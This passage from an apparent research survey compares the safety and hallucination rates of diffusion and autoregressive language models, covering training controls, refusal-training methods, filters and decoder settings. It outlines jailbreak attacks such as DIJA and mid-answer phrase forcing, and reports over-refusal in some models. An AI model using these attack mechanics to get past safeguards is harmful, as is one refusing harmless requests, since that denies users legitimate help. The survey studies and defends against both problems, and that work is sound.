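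They attribute the difference to the order in which the models write. LLaDA kept its most probable tokens at each step, and these were nearly always the next words in the sentence, so it wrote almost from left to right. Dream kept the tokens with the lowest entropy, meaning the least uncertainty, wherever they were. When asked about a mountain range, it had placed "Park" well ahead of the rest of the text by step 16. This explanation is plausible, but the models differ in training as well as decoding rule. Running each model with the other's rule would help separate the two causes.

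#### Broken answers

Some of the errors are not what people usually mean by hallucination. Guo and Tan had people label 200 faulty answers from the diffusion models. Some answers stopped too early. Others never became proper text and ended in repeated fragments or rows of zeros. Others switched to an unrelated topic, such as an answer about a mushroom's common name that went on to explain how to find the area of a triangle. Incomplete text was the most common fault in LLaDA (60% of its labelled answers), and a change of topic was the most common in Dream (58%).

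These figures don't show how much of the overall gap comes from broken text, because the paper describes the sample as hallucinated answers in one place and as broken ones in another. The distinction matters for safety because a fluent false statement can mislead someone, while a row of zeros is unlikely to. A better decoder might also remove the broken answers without making the model more knowledgeable.

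#### What the study can support

Guo and Tan acknowledge that they tested only one diffusion setting and excluded block-by-block decoding, which many practical systems use. They also note that the models had not been trained to denoise blocks as long as 1,024 tokens, so the error rates may not match those in ordinary use. They left out tests of whether a model is faithful to user-supplied text because those depend heavily on instruction training. The automatic judge was reasonably reliable, agreeing with human annotators on 84% to 91% of a sample from each task.

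LLaDA and Llama 3 are poorly matched for comparing factual knowledge. LLaDA was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion, so we would expect LLaDA to recall fewer facts even if the two paradigms were equally truthful. Its lower score on short questions is therefore weak evidence about how diffusion affects truthfulness.

The Dream pair is a much better comparison because both models started from the same weights. But Dream's further training used a different mixture of text and a different objective, and Dream used a different decoder. Any of these differences could have raised its hallucination rate.

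The results were less consistent for instruction-tuned models, which are closer to what people use:

| Diffusion model and AR comparison | Hallucination rate, diffusion | Hallucination rate, AR | Invented names accepted, diffusion | Invented names accepted, AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 94.80% | 81.15% | 87.10% | 96.30% |
| Dream-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.06% | 86.92% | 47.95% | 79.55% |
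| Fast-dLLM v2, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 91.19% | 86.92% | 78.60% | 79.55% |
| LLaDA2.0-mini, Ling-mini-2.0 | 89.89% | 90.58% | 39.25% | 80.20% |

All four diffusion models did better than their AR counterparts on invented names, which reverses the result for the base models. That doesn't mean they were better at distinguishing invented names from real ones. Dream often declined to discuss any medicine, real or invented. It wrote so little in the long-answer task that its 250 answers contained 23 claims in total, compared with 13,281 from Qwen2.5, so its high precision of 0.95 is meaningless.

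Guo and Tan treat this variation as noise from immature instruction training and base their conclusion on the other models. That is reasonable for a claim about the paradigm, but the instruction-tuned results, which show no clear winner, are more relevant to a claim about products.

### The missing control

The Dream comparison has no control model. The control would be a copy of Qwen2.5 trained further on the same 580 billion tokens with its original next-token objective.

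The BYOD models show how misleading a comparison without one can be. Kuiper and Bagheri compared each converted model with its unchanged source. Their conversion data included the official practice questions for two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag, and three of the four converted models beat their sources on both. On MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU that was not in the data, three of the four did worse than their sources:

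| | MMLU, source | MMLU, converted | MMLU-Pro, source | MMLU-Pro, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.8% | 68.8% | 44.8% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6% | 59.2% | 41.6% | 30.4% |
| Ministral 8B | 54.4% | 57.6% | 32.8% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.6% | 56.8% | 42.4% | 28.8% |

The gains on MMLU most likely came from training on similar questions. An autoregressive copy trained on the same data would probably have improved too, and the apparent benefit of diffusion might have disappeared.

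Besides the comparison by Fu and colleagues described earlier, at least one other study includes such a control. Cheng, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *SDAR*, gave two copies of each Qwen3 model the same 50 billion tokens of further training, one with a block-diffusion objective and the other with the AR objective. Both copies then had the same instruction training. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the control changes the conclusion completely:

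| MATH-500 | Original Qwen3 | AR control | Converted to diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 43.5 | 62.0 | 63.2 |
| 30 billion parameters | 59.0 | 76.8 | 77.8 |

Compared with the originals, the diffusion models gained about 19 points. Compared with the controls, they gained about one. Nearly all of the improvement came from things that both copies shared. (The scores for the original models come from Qwen's own report and may also reflect a different test procedure.)

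Across 18 benchmarks, the larger diffusion model beat its control on nine, tied on one and lost on eight. Cheng and colleagues count 11 wins or ties, but they printed one loss of 3.5 points as a gain. The results on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, are relevant to the hallucination study. The diffusion models scored 2.4 and 0.7 points below their controls at the two smaller sizes, and 1.0 and 9.4 points above them at the two larger ones. The 9.4-point lead probably overstates the diffusion model's advantage, because the 30-billion-parameter control scored lower than the 8-billion-parameter control. Still, these results don't suggest that conversion must make a model worse at recalling facts.

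Cheng and colleagues' findings may not apply to Dream. Their models wrote in blocks of four tokens with four denoising steps per block, so they filled in one token per step on average and stayed close to left-to-right writing. But Guo and Tan let Dream work on up to 1,024 positions at once.

Training two models on the same data does not remove differences in decoding. Cheng and colleagues also built a pair of 30-billion-parameter science models with identical data at every stage, and they attribute any difference between the two to the choice of AR or diffusion. On one set of coding problems, the AR model scored 46.3. The diffusion model scored 42.3 when it always chose the most likely token and 51.4 when it sampled at random, so which model scored higher depended on a decoder setting.

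Both studies with a control measured capability. A safety version would use the same design and add an attack test. Suppose it gave these made-up attack success rates:

| Model | Decoder | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Left to right | 12% |
| Source after further AR training | Left to right | 20% |
| Source after conversion | Left to right | 21% |
| Source after conversion | Diffusion | 15% |

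A tester who compared only the source model with the finished diffusion model would conclude that conversion lowered safety by 3 points. The other two rows separate the effects of each step. Further training of any kind lowered safety by 8 points, perhaps because the new data contained few refusals. Learning to denoise lowered it by one more point, and generating by diffusion then raised it by 6. The diffusion model is therefore 5 points safer than an AR model that had the same training.

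Computing time is no longer a good reason to leave out the control. The BYOD method needs only a few hours on one processor, and an AR control arm should take about as long. But the models BYOD produces still generate poor text. In one test, 28% of the programs from a converted Llama model were not valid code, while the original model made no such errors. An attack test on models like these needs to count incoherent answers separately so that they aren't recorded as safe. An exact control for DiffusionGemma would need the training data and rewards that Google used as well as the released weights.

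## Safety training and deployment filters

Two models with the same pretraining can differ in what their developers trained them to refuse. In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave copies of the released LLaDA chat model different kinds of further training, then ran the same five attacks on each. On average, the attacks succeeded 60.2% of the time against the original and between 6.8% and 59.3% of the time against the copies. One copy was trained only on safe, helpful answers, with no refusals. The simplest attack, a fixed prompt not tailored to the model, succeeded against that copy 44.0% of the time, compared with 14.6% for the original. Every copy was a diffusion model with the same network, so the paradigm cannot explain these differences.

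Released diffusion models also vary widely in safety. *DiffuGuard* found that Dream was the safest family it tested and MMaDA the weakest, although the weakest MMaDA model was built on LLaDA. It attributed this weakness to MMaDA's extra training in long reasoning but did not test that explanation.

### What developers document

Nie and colleagues list the training stages of LLaDA and several AR models. Ye and colleagues describe Dream's training. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the preference training that turned LLaDA into LLaDA 1.5. Preference training teaches a model to favour the better answer in each pair it is shown.

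| Chat model | Supervised tuning | Preference or reward training | Refusal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 4.5 million pairs | None | Not mentioned |
| LLaDA 1.5 | Same as LLaDA | 350,000 preference pairs | Safety not among the topics named |
| Dream 7B | 1.8 million pairs | None | Not stated |
| DiffusionGemma | Yes, amount undisclosed | Reinforcement learning with distillation | Not stated |
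| LLaMA 3 8B | Yes | Yes | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 million pairs | 150,000 pairs | – |
| Gemma 4 26B | Yes | Yes | Training to meet Google's safety policies, no amounts given |

(A dash means that Nie and colleagues did not cover the point, not that the developer kept it secret.)

LLaDA and Dream had no preference or reward training, but the AR models they are usually compared with had. Dream's supervised data came partly from Tulu 3, a public collection that includes refusals, and Ye and colleagues do not say whether they kept those examples. DiffusionGemma started from a model that already had safety training, and NVIDIA (2026) does not say in the model card whether DiffusionGemma's later training included refusals. A tester therefore cannot attribute a difference in refusals within any of these pairs to the paradigm alone.

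Guo and Tan avoided most of this problem in their hallucination study by testing mainly base models, which have had no instruction or safety training. Attack tests on base models measure how a model behaves before it is trained to refuse, but people use models after that training. A base model may also fail to give a harmful answer only because it doesn't follow instructions well. And testing base models can't show whether models of one paradigm learn to refuse more easily than models of the other, which may be the most useful thing for a developer to know.

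### When over-refusal looks like safety

More safety training is not always better. *RISA* (2026) cites earlier work in which a small amount of safety data made models safer, but too much made them refuse safe prompts. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain that this happens because the harmful requests used in training also contain harmless wording, and the model learns to refuse in response to either kind of wording.

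As released, Dream had an average attack success rate of 40.2% in tests by Jeung and colleagues, compared with 60.2% for LLaDA. But when they sent both models 70 long, harmless prompts that looked harmful, LLaDA complied with 39 and Dream with only 10. Some of Dream's apparent safety may therefore come from refusing almost anything that looks dangerous.

### Two methods designed for diffusion

Ordinary refusal training pairs harmful requests with complete refusals, such as an apology. This suits autoregressive models, because their first few words usually determine whether they refuse. Diffusion models can write in any order, and an attack called DIJA exploits this by giving the model a harmful answer with gaps to fill.

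A2D trains the model to refuse at any point in the answer. It takes a harmful answer, masks a random share of the tokens, and teaches the model to put the end-of-text token in every gap. With safe answers, the model learns to restore the original tokens as usual. If $M$ is the set of masked positions and $\tilde y$ the partly masked answer to a request $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i\in M}\log p(y_i^{*}\mid x,\tilde y)$$

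where the target $y_i^{*}$ is the end-of-text token for a harmful answer and the original token for a safe one. Because the share of masked tokens varies from almost none to all of them, the model practises stopping at every stage of denoising.

| Average attack success rate | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 60.2% | 58.4% | 40.2% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 51.5% | 49.6% | 36.4% |
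| Preference training | 21.6% | 48.6% | 22.7% |
| A2D | 6.8% | 9.1% | 2.8% |

The difference was greatest on DIJA, which succeeded against LLaDA 79.6% of the time after ordinary refusal training and 1.3% after A2D. Without DIJA, LLaDA's average attack success rates would be 44.5% and 8.3%, so the gain does not depend on that one attack.

However, the comparison slightly favours A2D, because its training data included safe answers to preserve normal behaviour, while the refusal-trained models saw only harmful requests. That may be why LLaDA complied with 18 of the 70 harmless prompts after refusal training and 33 after A2D. The A2D figure is still six lower than the original model's, although Jeung and colleagues describe A2D as avoiding false rejections on these prompts. Matching the training would also require knowing how much data they used, but they report 30,000 examples in the main text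 and 3,021 in the appendix.

Xie, Song and Luo (2026), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, propose MOSA, a method that concentrates on the middle of the answer. They first forced phrases into LLaDA's answers at different positions. When the phrase came at the start, the model often began to comply but soon returned to refusing. Attacks that placed a phrase such as "The next step is" further into the answer were more effective, and they succeeded more often the later the phrase came.

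They then tested whether an attacker could cause such phrases by changing only the prompt. A method that uses the model's gradients to search for effective wording succeeded 33% of the time when the target was the first token, but only 2% when it was the thirtieth. Xie and colleagues think LLaDA's tendency to generate text almost from left to right protects the middle of a response.

MOSA rewards the model for making a refusal likely somewhere between the 20th and 60th tokens. For a refusal $s^{+}$ and a harmful sentence $s^{-}$, the reward is

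$$R=\max_{k}\log p_k(s^{+})-\max_{k}\log p_k(s^{-})$$

where $p_k(s)$ is the probability the model gives to sentence $s$ starting at position $k$ in that range. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from the original. The refusals contain an end marker, so that even a successful attack draws only a short answer.

The baseline used the same training but aimed it at the first tokens, so this comparison is cleaner than the one for A2D. The average success rate of eight attacks on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, was about 74% for the original model, 30% for the baseline and 8% for MOSA. MOSA had little effect on scores in mathematics, general knowledge and coding. But those tests do not measure over-refusal, and Xie and colleagues observed that MOSA sometimes defeats an attack by making the answer incoherent.

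MOSA depends on attackers being unable to reach the middle of the answer. DIJA reaches it directly, but none of the eight attacks does. This matters more for a model whose weights anyone can download than for a chat service that accepts only prompts. All the MOSA results are for LLaDA, so they can't show whether the method would give diffusion models an advantage over AR models.

### The same recipe or the best one for each

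Suppose a tester wants to compare LLaDA with LLaMA 3.1 and can choose the safety training. One option is to give both models the same recipe. The other is to give each the recipe that suits it best. Jeung and colleagues also tried a simple version of A2D on two AR models, and their results show how much depends on this choice. The table averages the four attacks that they ran on both paradigms:

| | As released | After A2D |
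|---|---|---|
| LLaDA (diffusion) | 54.6% | 8.3% |
| LLaMA 3.1 (AR) | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| Dream (diffusion) | 29.2% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (AR) | 27.4% | 4.1% |

As released, LLaMA 3.1 is 21 points safer than LLaDA. When both models have had A2D, LLaDA is 7 points safer. Comparing LLaDA after A2D with LLaMA 3.1 as released would make LLaDA, the diffusion model, look 26 points safer, even though A2D would also remove more than half of the successful attacks on LLaMA.

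This is a good argument for using the same recipe. If only one model gets the new training, nobody can tell whether the training or the paradigm made it safer. Letting each side choose its own recipe also favors the paradigm that has been studied more. Developers have worked on safety training for AR models for years, while the diffusion methods are new and their inventors have done much of the testing.

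But the same training recipe rarely suits both kinds of model equally well. The AR version of A2D was a preliminary adaptation that only taught the model to stop after a harmful opening, so LLaMA's 15.0% may reflect a poor fit. Ordinary refusal training favors AR models instead. It barely helped LLaDA, and it raised PAIR's success rate against Dream from 11.0% to 31.9%. PAIR is an attack that keeps revising its prompt in response to the model's answers. The vision researchers had the same problem when a training recipe that worked for one network failed on the other.

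Some training recipes cannot be copied exactly to a diffusion model. Direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training, needs the probability of each answer, which a diffusion model can only estimate. Zhu and colleagues reduced the noise in the estimate by averaging over more random maskings. Going from one masking to eight cut the variance of the training signal from 44.0 to 1.0 and raised LLaDA's score on a mathematics test from 80.1% to 83.3%, but took about eight times as much computation. An experimenter therefore cannot match both the computation and the quality of the training signal across models.

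Even within one paradigm, two models trained with the same data and objective may not learn the same thing. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, applied three safety training methods to three AR models and found that both the method and the model's architecture affected how the model computed its refusals internally.

The two options estimate different quantities. A shared recipe estimates the effect of the paradigm under one kind of safety training, and separate recipes estimate how safe a careful developer could make each model. A good report can give both, provided that each paradigm gets equal tuning effort:

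1. Choose several recipes, including at least one developed for each paradigm, and try all of them on both models.
2. Give each model the same tuning budget, and state whether that means the number of trials or the amount of computation. In the A2D study, one step of preference training took three times as much computation as a step of A2D.
3. Select settings using attacks that are not in the final test, and reject any version that refuses too many harmless requests.
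4. Publish the result for every recipe on both models, and mark the best result for each.

If the diffusion model is safer than the autoregressive model under every safety-training recipe, the diffusion paradigm is a plausible cause. If the ranking changes with the recipe, researchers have to state which recipe their safety claim applies to. Jeung and colleagues made only part of this comparison, because they did not give the autoregressive models ordinary refusal training or test them for over-refusal.

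### Models available only through an interface

Someone testing a commercial model such as Mercury 2 cannot change its safety training and may not know what the company has added to the model. A company can add a filter that blocks prompts, another that checks answers, and a system prompt (hidden instructions placed before the user's message). Google DeepMind, for example, offers developers a separate classifier that detects content violating its policies.

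If a model gives harmful answers to a share $a$ of requests, and the filters stop a share $c$ of those answers, the tester sees an attack success rate of

$$a(1-c)$$

Suppose an AR model gives harmful answers 30% of the time and its filters stop two thirds of them. A tester would measure a rate of 10%. If a diffusion model gives harmful answers 20% of the time and its filters stop a quarter of them, the tester would measure 15%. The AR product is safer, although its underlying model is less safe.

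If the filters only block text, they can lower the measured rate but not raise it, so the tester can still conclude that the underlying model's own rate is at least as high. Suppose a diffusion product scores 25% and an AR model with no filters scores 15% on the same requests. Apart from sampling error, the underlying diffusion model must be less safe on those requests than the AR model. If the product had scored 5%, the tester could not tell which model was safer, because the diffusion model might have scored above 15% without the filters.

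This reasoning applies to the model and its system prompt as one unit, because the same system prompt can affect two models differently and can make one of them less safe. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, a fixed safety reminder worked well on Dream but raised the average attack success rate on LLaDA from 41.4% to 50.7%.

Some interfaces return an error code when a filter blocks a request, and a tester should count these blocks separately from refusals the model wrote. The tester should do the same for harmless requests, since a filter can also cause over-refusal. Companies can change filters and system prompts without notice, so it is best to test both products over the same few days and publish the dates.

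With open models, a tester can measure a filter's effect directly by running each model with and without the same filter. The safety tests in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* and DiffusionGemma's evaluations both ran without filters, so their results can't be compared with scores from a filtered commercial interface.

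## Matching decoding settings

A model's attack success rate depends partly on the decoder, so it can change even when the weights, safety training and filters stay the same. Autoregressive (AR) and diffusion models share only some decoder settings, so a tester can't match their decoding just by giving both the same values.

### Settings with and without a counterpart

A diffusion program commits a token when it fixes that token in the draft. Truncation, which both paradigms allow, removes the least likely tokens before sampling.

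| Setting | AR model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Applies once, when the program picks a token | Applies to many positions at every step, and can change between steps |
| Truncation | Available | Available at each position |
| Denoising steps | No counterpart | Determine how many tokens the program fills in per pass |
| Block length | No counterpart | From a few tokens to the whole answer |
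| Order of commitment | Always left to right | Random, most confident first, or another rule |
| Re-masking | No counterpart | Returns doubtful predictions to masks or random tokens |
| Stopping rule | An end-of-text token | An end-of-text token, sometimes with a rule for finishing each block early |
| Maximum length | A limit | A limit, or in plain masked diffusion the size of the draft itself |

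LLaDA commits a few of its predictions and masks the others again, so the order of commitment and re-masking are a single choice. Revising a committed token is a separate ability, which plain masked diffusion lacks. *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* (von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues, 2025) added it by training a model on a mixture of masks and random tokens. In a draft that called Mexico City the largest city in France, the model changed "France" to "Mexico". Allowing such revisions could therefore change a model's hallucination rate.

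Some models can generate text in several orders. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (Karami and Ghodsi, 2026) describes a model that can write from left to right, or write the openings of several passages first and then extend them all in parallel.

DiffusionGemma has decoding settings with no equivalent in Gemma 4, which generates text from left to right. One is the entropy budget, which limits how much uncertainty the decoder accepts in the tokens it keeps at each step. SGLang, a program for running language models, sets this budget to 0.1 by default.

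### Why temperature zero does not equalise two models

At temperature zero, a program always picks the most likely token. Guo and Tan used this setting for every model in their hallucination study. It makes results easier to repeat, but two decoders can still turn the same probabilities into opposite answers. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the first two words of its reply to a harmful request:

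| First two words | Probability |
|---|---|
| Sorry but | 33% |
| Sorry I | 22% |
| Sure I | 45% |

An AR decoder chooses the first word using only that word's probability. "Sorry" has a probability of 55%, so the decoder picks it, then adds "but", and the model refuses.

A diffusion decoder that fills in the most confident word first would start with "I" in the second position, because its probability of 67% is the highest at either position. Given "I", the first word is "Sure" with a probability of 45/67, or 67%, so the model complies. If the decoder had to fill in both words in one step, it would write "Sorry I". The temperature is zero in all three cases.

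Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always remove randomness from a diffusion model. Two runs can still differ if the program commits tokens in a random order. DiffusionGemma also starts from random tokens. According to SGLang's documentation, DiffusionGemma's sampler outputs the most likely token at each position, even though the recommended temperature never reaches zero. The temperature affects the drafts that come before the output. Google recommends a high temperature at first to encourage exploration and a lower one later to settle the tokens. Setting it to zero would be an unusual way to run the model, and would remove that exploration but keep the random start.

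### How a rounding limit made diffusion text look better

The clearest case of a decoder reversing a comparison involves text quality. Around 2023 and 2024, several papers reported that masked diffusion models wrote better text than AR models when they used enough denoising steps. They measured quality by generative perplexity, which is how unpredictable the generated text is to a separate language model. Lower scores are supposed to mean better text, but repetitive text also scores low because it is predictable.

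*Masked Diffusion Models Are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares an AR model with two diffusion models that had the same network design and training configuration. With the original sampling code, the diffusion models began to score better than the AR model at about 2,000 sampling steps. Near 50,000 steps their score fell below 15, which is exceptionally low, but one of these samples was mostly the word "lane".

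They traced the problem to the way the code drew random tokens. For each option $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the program draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1, and picks the option with the largest value of

$$\log \pi_i + g_i, \qquad g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$$

This gives every option its correct chance of selection only if $u_i$ can come arbitrarily close to 1. An unlikely option needs a very large $g_i$ to be selected. The largest 32-bit number below 1 is $1-2^{-24}$, which limits $g_i$ to about 16.6. With 64-bit numbers, the limit is about 36.7.

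The limit matters because the program used the same draw to decide whether to fill in a position at all. With 10,000 evenly spaced steps, each position has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being filled at the first step. A word that should fill it 0.1% of the time therefore has a probability of only one in ten million at that step. For such rare options, the exact formula that Zheng and colleagues derived comes close to

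$$\pi' \approx \pi \, e^{-2^{-24}/\pi}$$

where $\pi'$ is the probability the program actually uses. For the first step, this gives the following rates of selection, as a share of the correct rate:

| Probability of the word, if the position is filled | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 55% | 0.3% | almost 0% |

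The sampling error replaced rare words with common ones, much as a lower temperature would. Adding steps made the error worse, although more steps should have made the sampling more accurate. The error also caused the program to fill in some positions too early, which further reduced variety.

To confirm the cause, Zheng and colleagues ran the sampler with 64-bit numbers, then imposed the 32-bit limit on them artificially. They measured variety by entropy, calculated from how often each token appears in a text:

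| Sampling | Generative perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 31.2 | 5.17 |
| 64-bit | 126.1 | 5.66 |
| 64-bit with the 32-bit limit | 28.6 | 5.12 |

A text would have an entropy of 5.66 if it used 287 different tokens equally often, and 5.17 if it used 176. The test used only eight samples per version, but the difference is large, and the third row shows that the limit alone was enough to produce it.

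In a fuller comparison with 64-bit sampling, all the models had normal entropy, between 5.6 and 5.7, but the diffusion models' perplexity was around 100, while the AR model's was below 40. Reducing the diffusion models' temperature lowered their perplexity but made their text less varied, and at equal entropy their perplexity was still much higher than the AR model's.

AR models commonly use the same trick with 32-bit numbers and have no noticeable problem. They fill one position per pass, so a word with a 0.1% chance keeps that chance instead of having it divided across thousands of steps. Using the same numerical precision for both kinds of model therefore did not make the comparison fair.

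Later work reports perplexity and entropy together. *UNIFUSION* (2026) gives both for 16 to 256 denoising steps, averaged over five random seeds. As steps increased, the perplexity of its small model fell from 143.9 to 97.8 while entropy rose slightly from 5.25 to 5.26, so the improvement did not come from repetition. Three rival methods had lower perplexity but also lower entropy, between 5.01 and 5.16. High entropy alone does not indicate good text either, since one model with an entropy of 5.51 had a perplexity of 494 and wrote text that resembled noise.

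*Generative Frontiers* (2026) runs each model at a range of temperatures and plots perplexity against entropy as a curve. It shows that comparing models at different points on the same curves can produce rankings that seem to contradict each other.

### What a lower temperature does to a safety score

The same kind of error could distort an attack success rate. Suppose the first token decides whether a model complies, and only two tokens are possible. If the complying token has probability $p$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

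$$p_T=\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $T = 0.8$, this is $0.00316/(0.00316+0.98752)$, or 0.32%. Over 1,000 requests, the expected number of harmful answers falls from 10 to about 3. If a diffusion sampler had this effect by accident, a tester could conclude that diffusion made the model three times safer.

A lower temperature can also make a model less safe:

| Chance of complying at temperature 1 | At 0.8 | At 0.4 |
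|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.32% | 0.001% |
| 20% | 15% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 85% | 97% |

Lowering the temperature makes the more likely response even more likely. It therefore reduces harmful answers from a model that usually refuses and increases them from one that usually complies. The size of the change also depends on how probability is spread across the possible tokens. For example, if 100 tokens each have a probability of 1%, changing the temperature makes no difference.

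Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much temperature and random seed affect real AR models. He sent 876 harmful requests to four models, at four temperatures with five seeds each, which gave 70,080 replies. A fifth model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose label changed between seeds at the same temperature:

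| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of requests received different labels. Larsen attributes this to small differences in how graphics processors round numbers and to inconsistent labelling. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at temperature zero came from the labelling alone.

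Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, but Larsen suggests that the replies may have become less coherent rather than safer. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. None of the requests used jailbreaks, so the results may not apply to attacks designed to get past a refusal.

### Studies that change only the decoder

In *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues examined how autoregressive and diffusion sampling affect refusals. They conclude that the sampling method plays a central role in safety, separate from what the model has learned. In some failures, they found that the model's internal state began to return towards refusal but did not reach it, and this partial return was not visible in the text. Their conclusion supports the claim that the decoder affects safety, but it doesn't settle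 which decoder is safer for a given model.

*DiffuGuard* compares rules for choosing which tokens to commit, with the weights unchanged. LLaDA and Dream normally commit the most confident predictions. One alternative chooses positions at random, and another mixes confidence with randomness, reducing the randomness to zero by the last step. The first three columns show attack success rates for WildJailbreak (a collection of ready-made jailbreaks) and two attacks designed for diffusion models. GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

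| Model and rule | WildJailbreak | PAD | DIJA | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, most confident | 24.0% | 93.7% | 98.7% | 74.7% |
| LLaDA, random | 20.7% | 88.7% | 96.0% | 63.9% |
| LLaDA, random at first | 21.0% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 71.7% |
| Dream, most confident | 3.3% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 77.5% |
| Dream, random | 2.3% | 96.4% | 79.2% | 70.6% |
| Dream, random at first | 2.4% | 98.1% | 80.2% | 76.4% |

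Random commitment lowered every attack success rate, but it also cost LLaDA 11 points in mathematics and Dream 7. Some of the apparent safety could therefore come from worse answers. The mixed rule is better evidence of a real effect. It lowered DIJA's success against Dream by 19 points and cost only about one point in mathematics. For LLaDA, the gains were small. (A fourth attack, AutoDAN, is harder to interpret because *DiffuGuard* gives two different success rates, 16.7% and 31.5%, for what should be the same full defence on LLaDA.)

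*DiffuGuard*'s explanation is that a confident, complying word can displace a refusal that is almost as likely. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in *Beyond Token Positions* by checking whether words typical of refusals, such as "sorry", were among the model's top predictions for the first 16 positions during denoising. Such a word appeared in 98% of the cases where LLaDA gave an unsafe answer, but the decoder committed one in only 4.1% of those cases. When LLaDA gave a safe answer, such a word always appeared, and the decoder committed it 98% of the time. The refusal signal lasted an average of 21 steps before safe answers and 7 before unsafe ones.

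Wang and colleagues then changed the decoder to commit a refusal word early. It does this when, for three steps in a row, refusal words have enough probability at a position, are clearly more probable than complying words such as "sure", and include one of the model's top candidates.

| Model and decoder | StrongREJECT | HarmBench | HarmBench with DIJA | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, usual | 1.3% | 28.8% | 40.5% | 54.7% |
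| LLaDA, early refusal | 1.6% | 23.3% | 34.0% | 54.4% |
| Dream, usual | 1.9% | 10.0% | 26.5% | 29.3% |
| Dream, early refusal | 0.0% | 5.3% | 12.8% | 29.1% |

The attack success rate fell on both versions of HarmBench for both models, and mathematics scores barely changed. LLaDA's rate on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, rose by about one answer. Wang and colleagues also used StrongREJECT to choose the refusal words, so HarmBench is the fairer test. They measured usefulness with mathematics and news classification, which would not show whether a model had started refusing harmless requests that look dangerous.

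Another method changes the predictions themselves. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, compare the current draft with a collection of known unsafe texts and estimate which words those texts would put in each gap. The decoder then moves the model's prediction away from that estimate:

$$p_{\text{safe}} = p_{\text{model}} + \beta\,(p_{\text{model}} - p_{\text{unsafe}})$$

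The weight $\beta$ grows as the draft becomes more similar to the unsafe texts. For example, if a word has a probability of 30% under the model and 90% under the unsafe texts, and $\beta$ is 0.2, the correction lowers the word's probability to 18%. Yusuf and colleagues apply this correction only from the start of denoising up to a chosen step, because correcting for too long can damage the text. They report large reductions in unsafe output and found that 500 to 1,000 unsafe examples provided most of the benefit.

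These studies show that a decoder can change safety without any change to the weights, but their baseline scores differ from one another by more than most of the effects they report. With its usual decoder, the released Dream chat model scored 77.5% on GSM8K in *DiffuGuard* and 29.3% in the study by Wang and colleagues. GSM8K's mathematics problems have definite answers, so grading is unlikely to explain the 48-point gap. Differences in prompts, answer length or denoising steps are more likely causes. A tester should therefore compare an improved decoder only with a baseline from the same study.

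### Three rules for matching

**Each developer's recommended settings** suit claims about a product, because most people will use them. NVIDIA's model card states that all DiffusionGemma evaluations used the recommended sampler, and SGLang's defaults follow the configuration file released with the model. But developers may choose settings for speed or benchmark scores rather than safety. A difference between two products on their recommended settings can't show whether the paradigm caused it. An assessment of misuse should also cover other settings, since users can change the settings of open-weight models.

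**Equal output entropy** is better for finding out whether one paradigm produces safer text at the same level of variety. The tester runs each model at several temperatures, measures entropy, and compares attack success where the entropies are equal. Here is a made-up example:

| Model | Temperature | Entropy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 0.8 | 5.3 | 18% |
| AR | 1.0 | 5.5 | 22% |
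| Diffusion | 1.0 | 5.2 | 14% |
| Diffusion | 1.2 | 5.6 | 24% |

At temperature 1.0, the diffusion model looks 8 points safer. At entropy 5.4, halfway between each model's two measurements, the rates are 20% for the AR model and 19% for the diffusion model. Nearly all the diffusion model's apparent advantage came from its less varied sampling.

The tester should measure entropy on harmless prompts. Refusals tend to use the same few phrases, so a model that refuses more often will have lower entropy on harmful prompts, and raising its temperature to match the other model would penalise it for refusing. Entropy also depends on text length and on the tokenizer, so the tester should cut the samples to equal length and count tokens with one tokenizer for both models. If diffusion training itself makes text less varied, entropy is a mediator, and matching it removes part of the paradigm's total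 effect.

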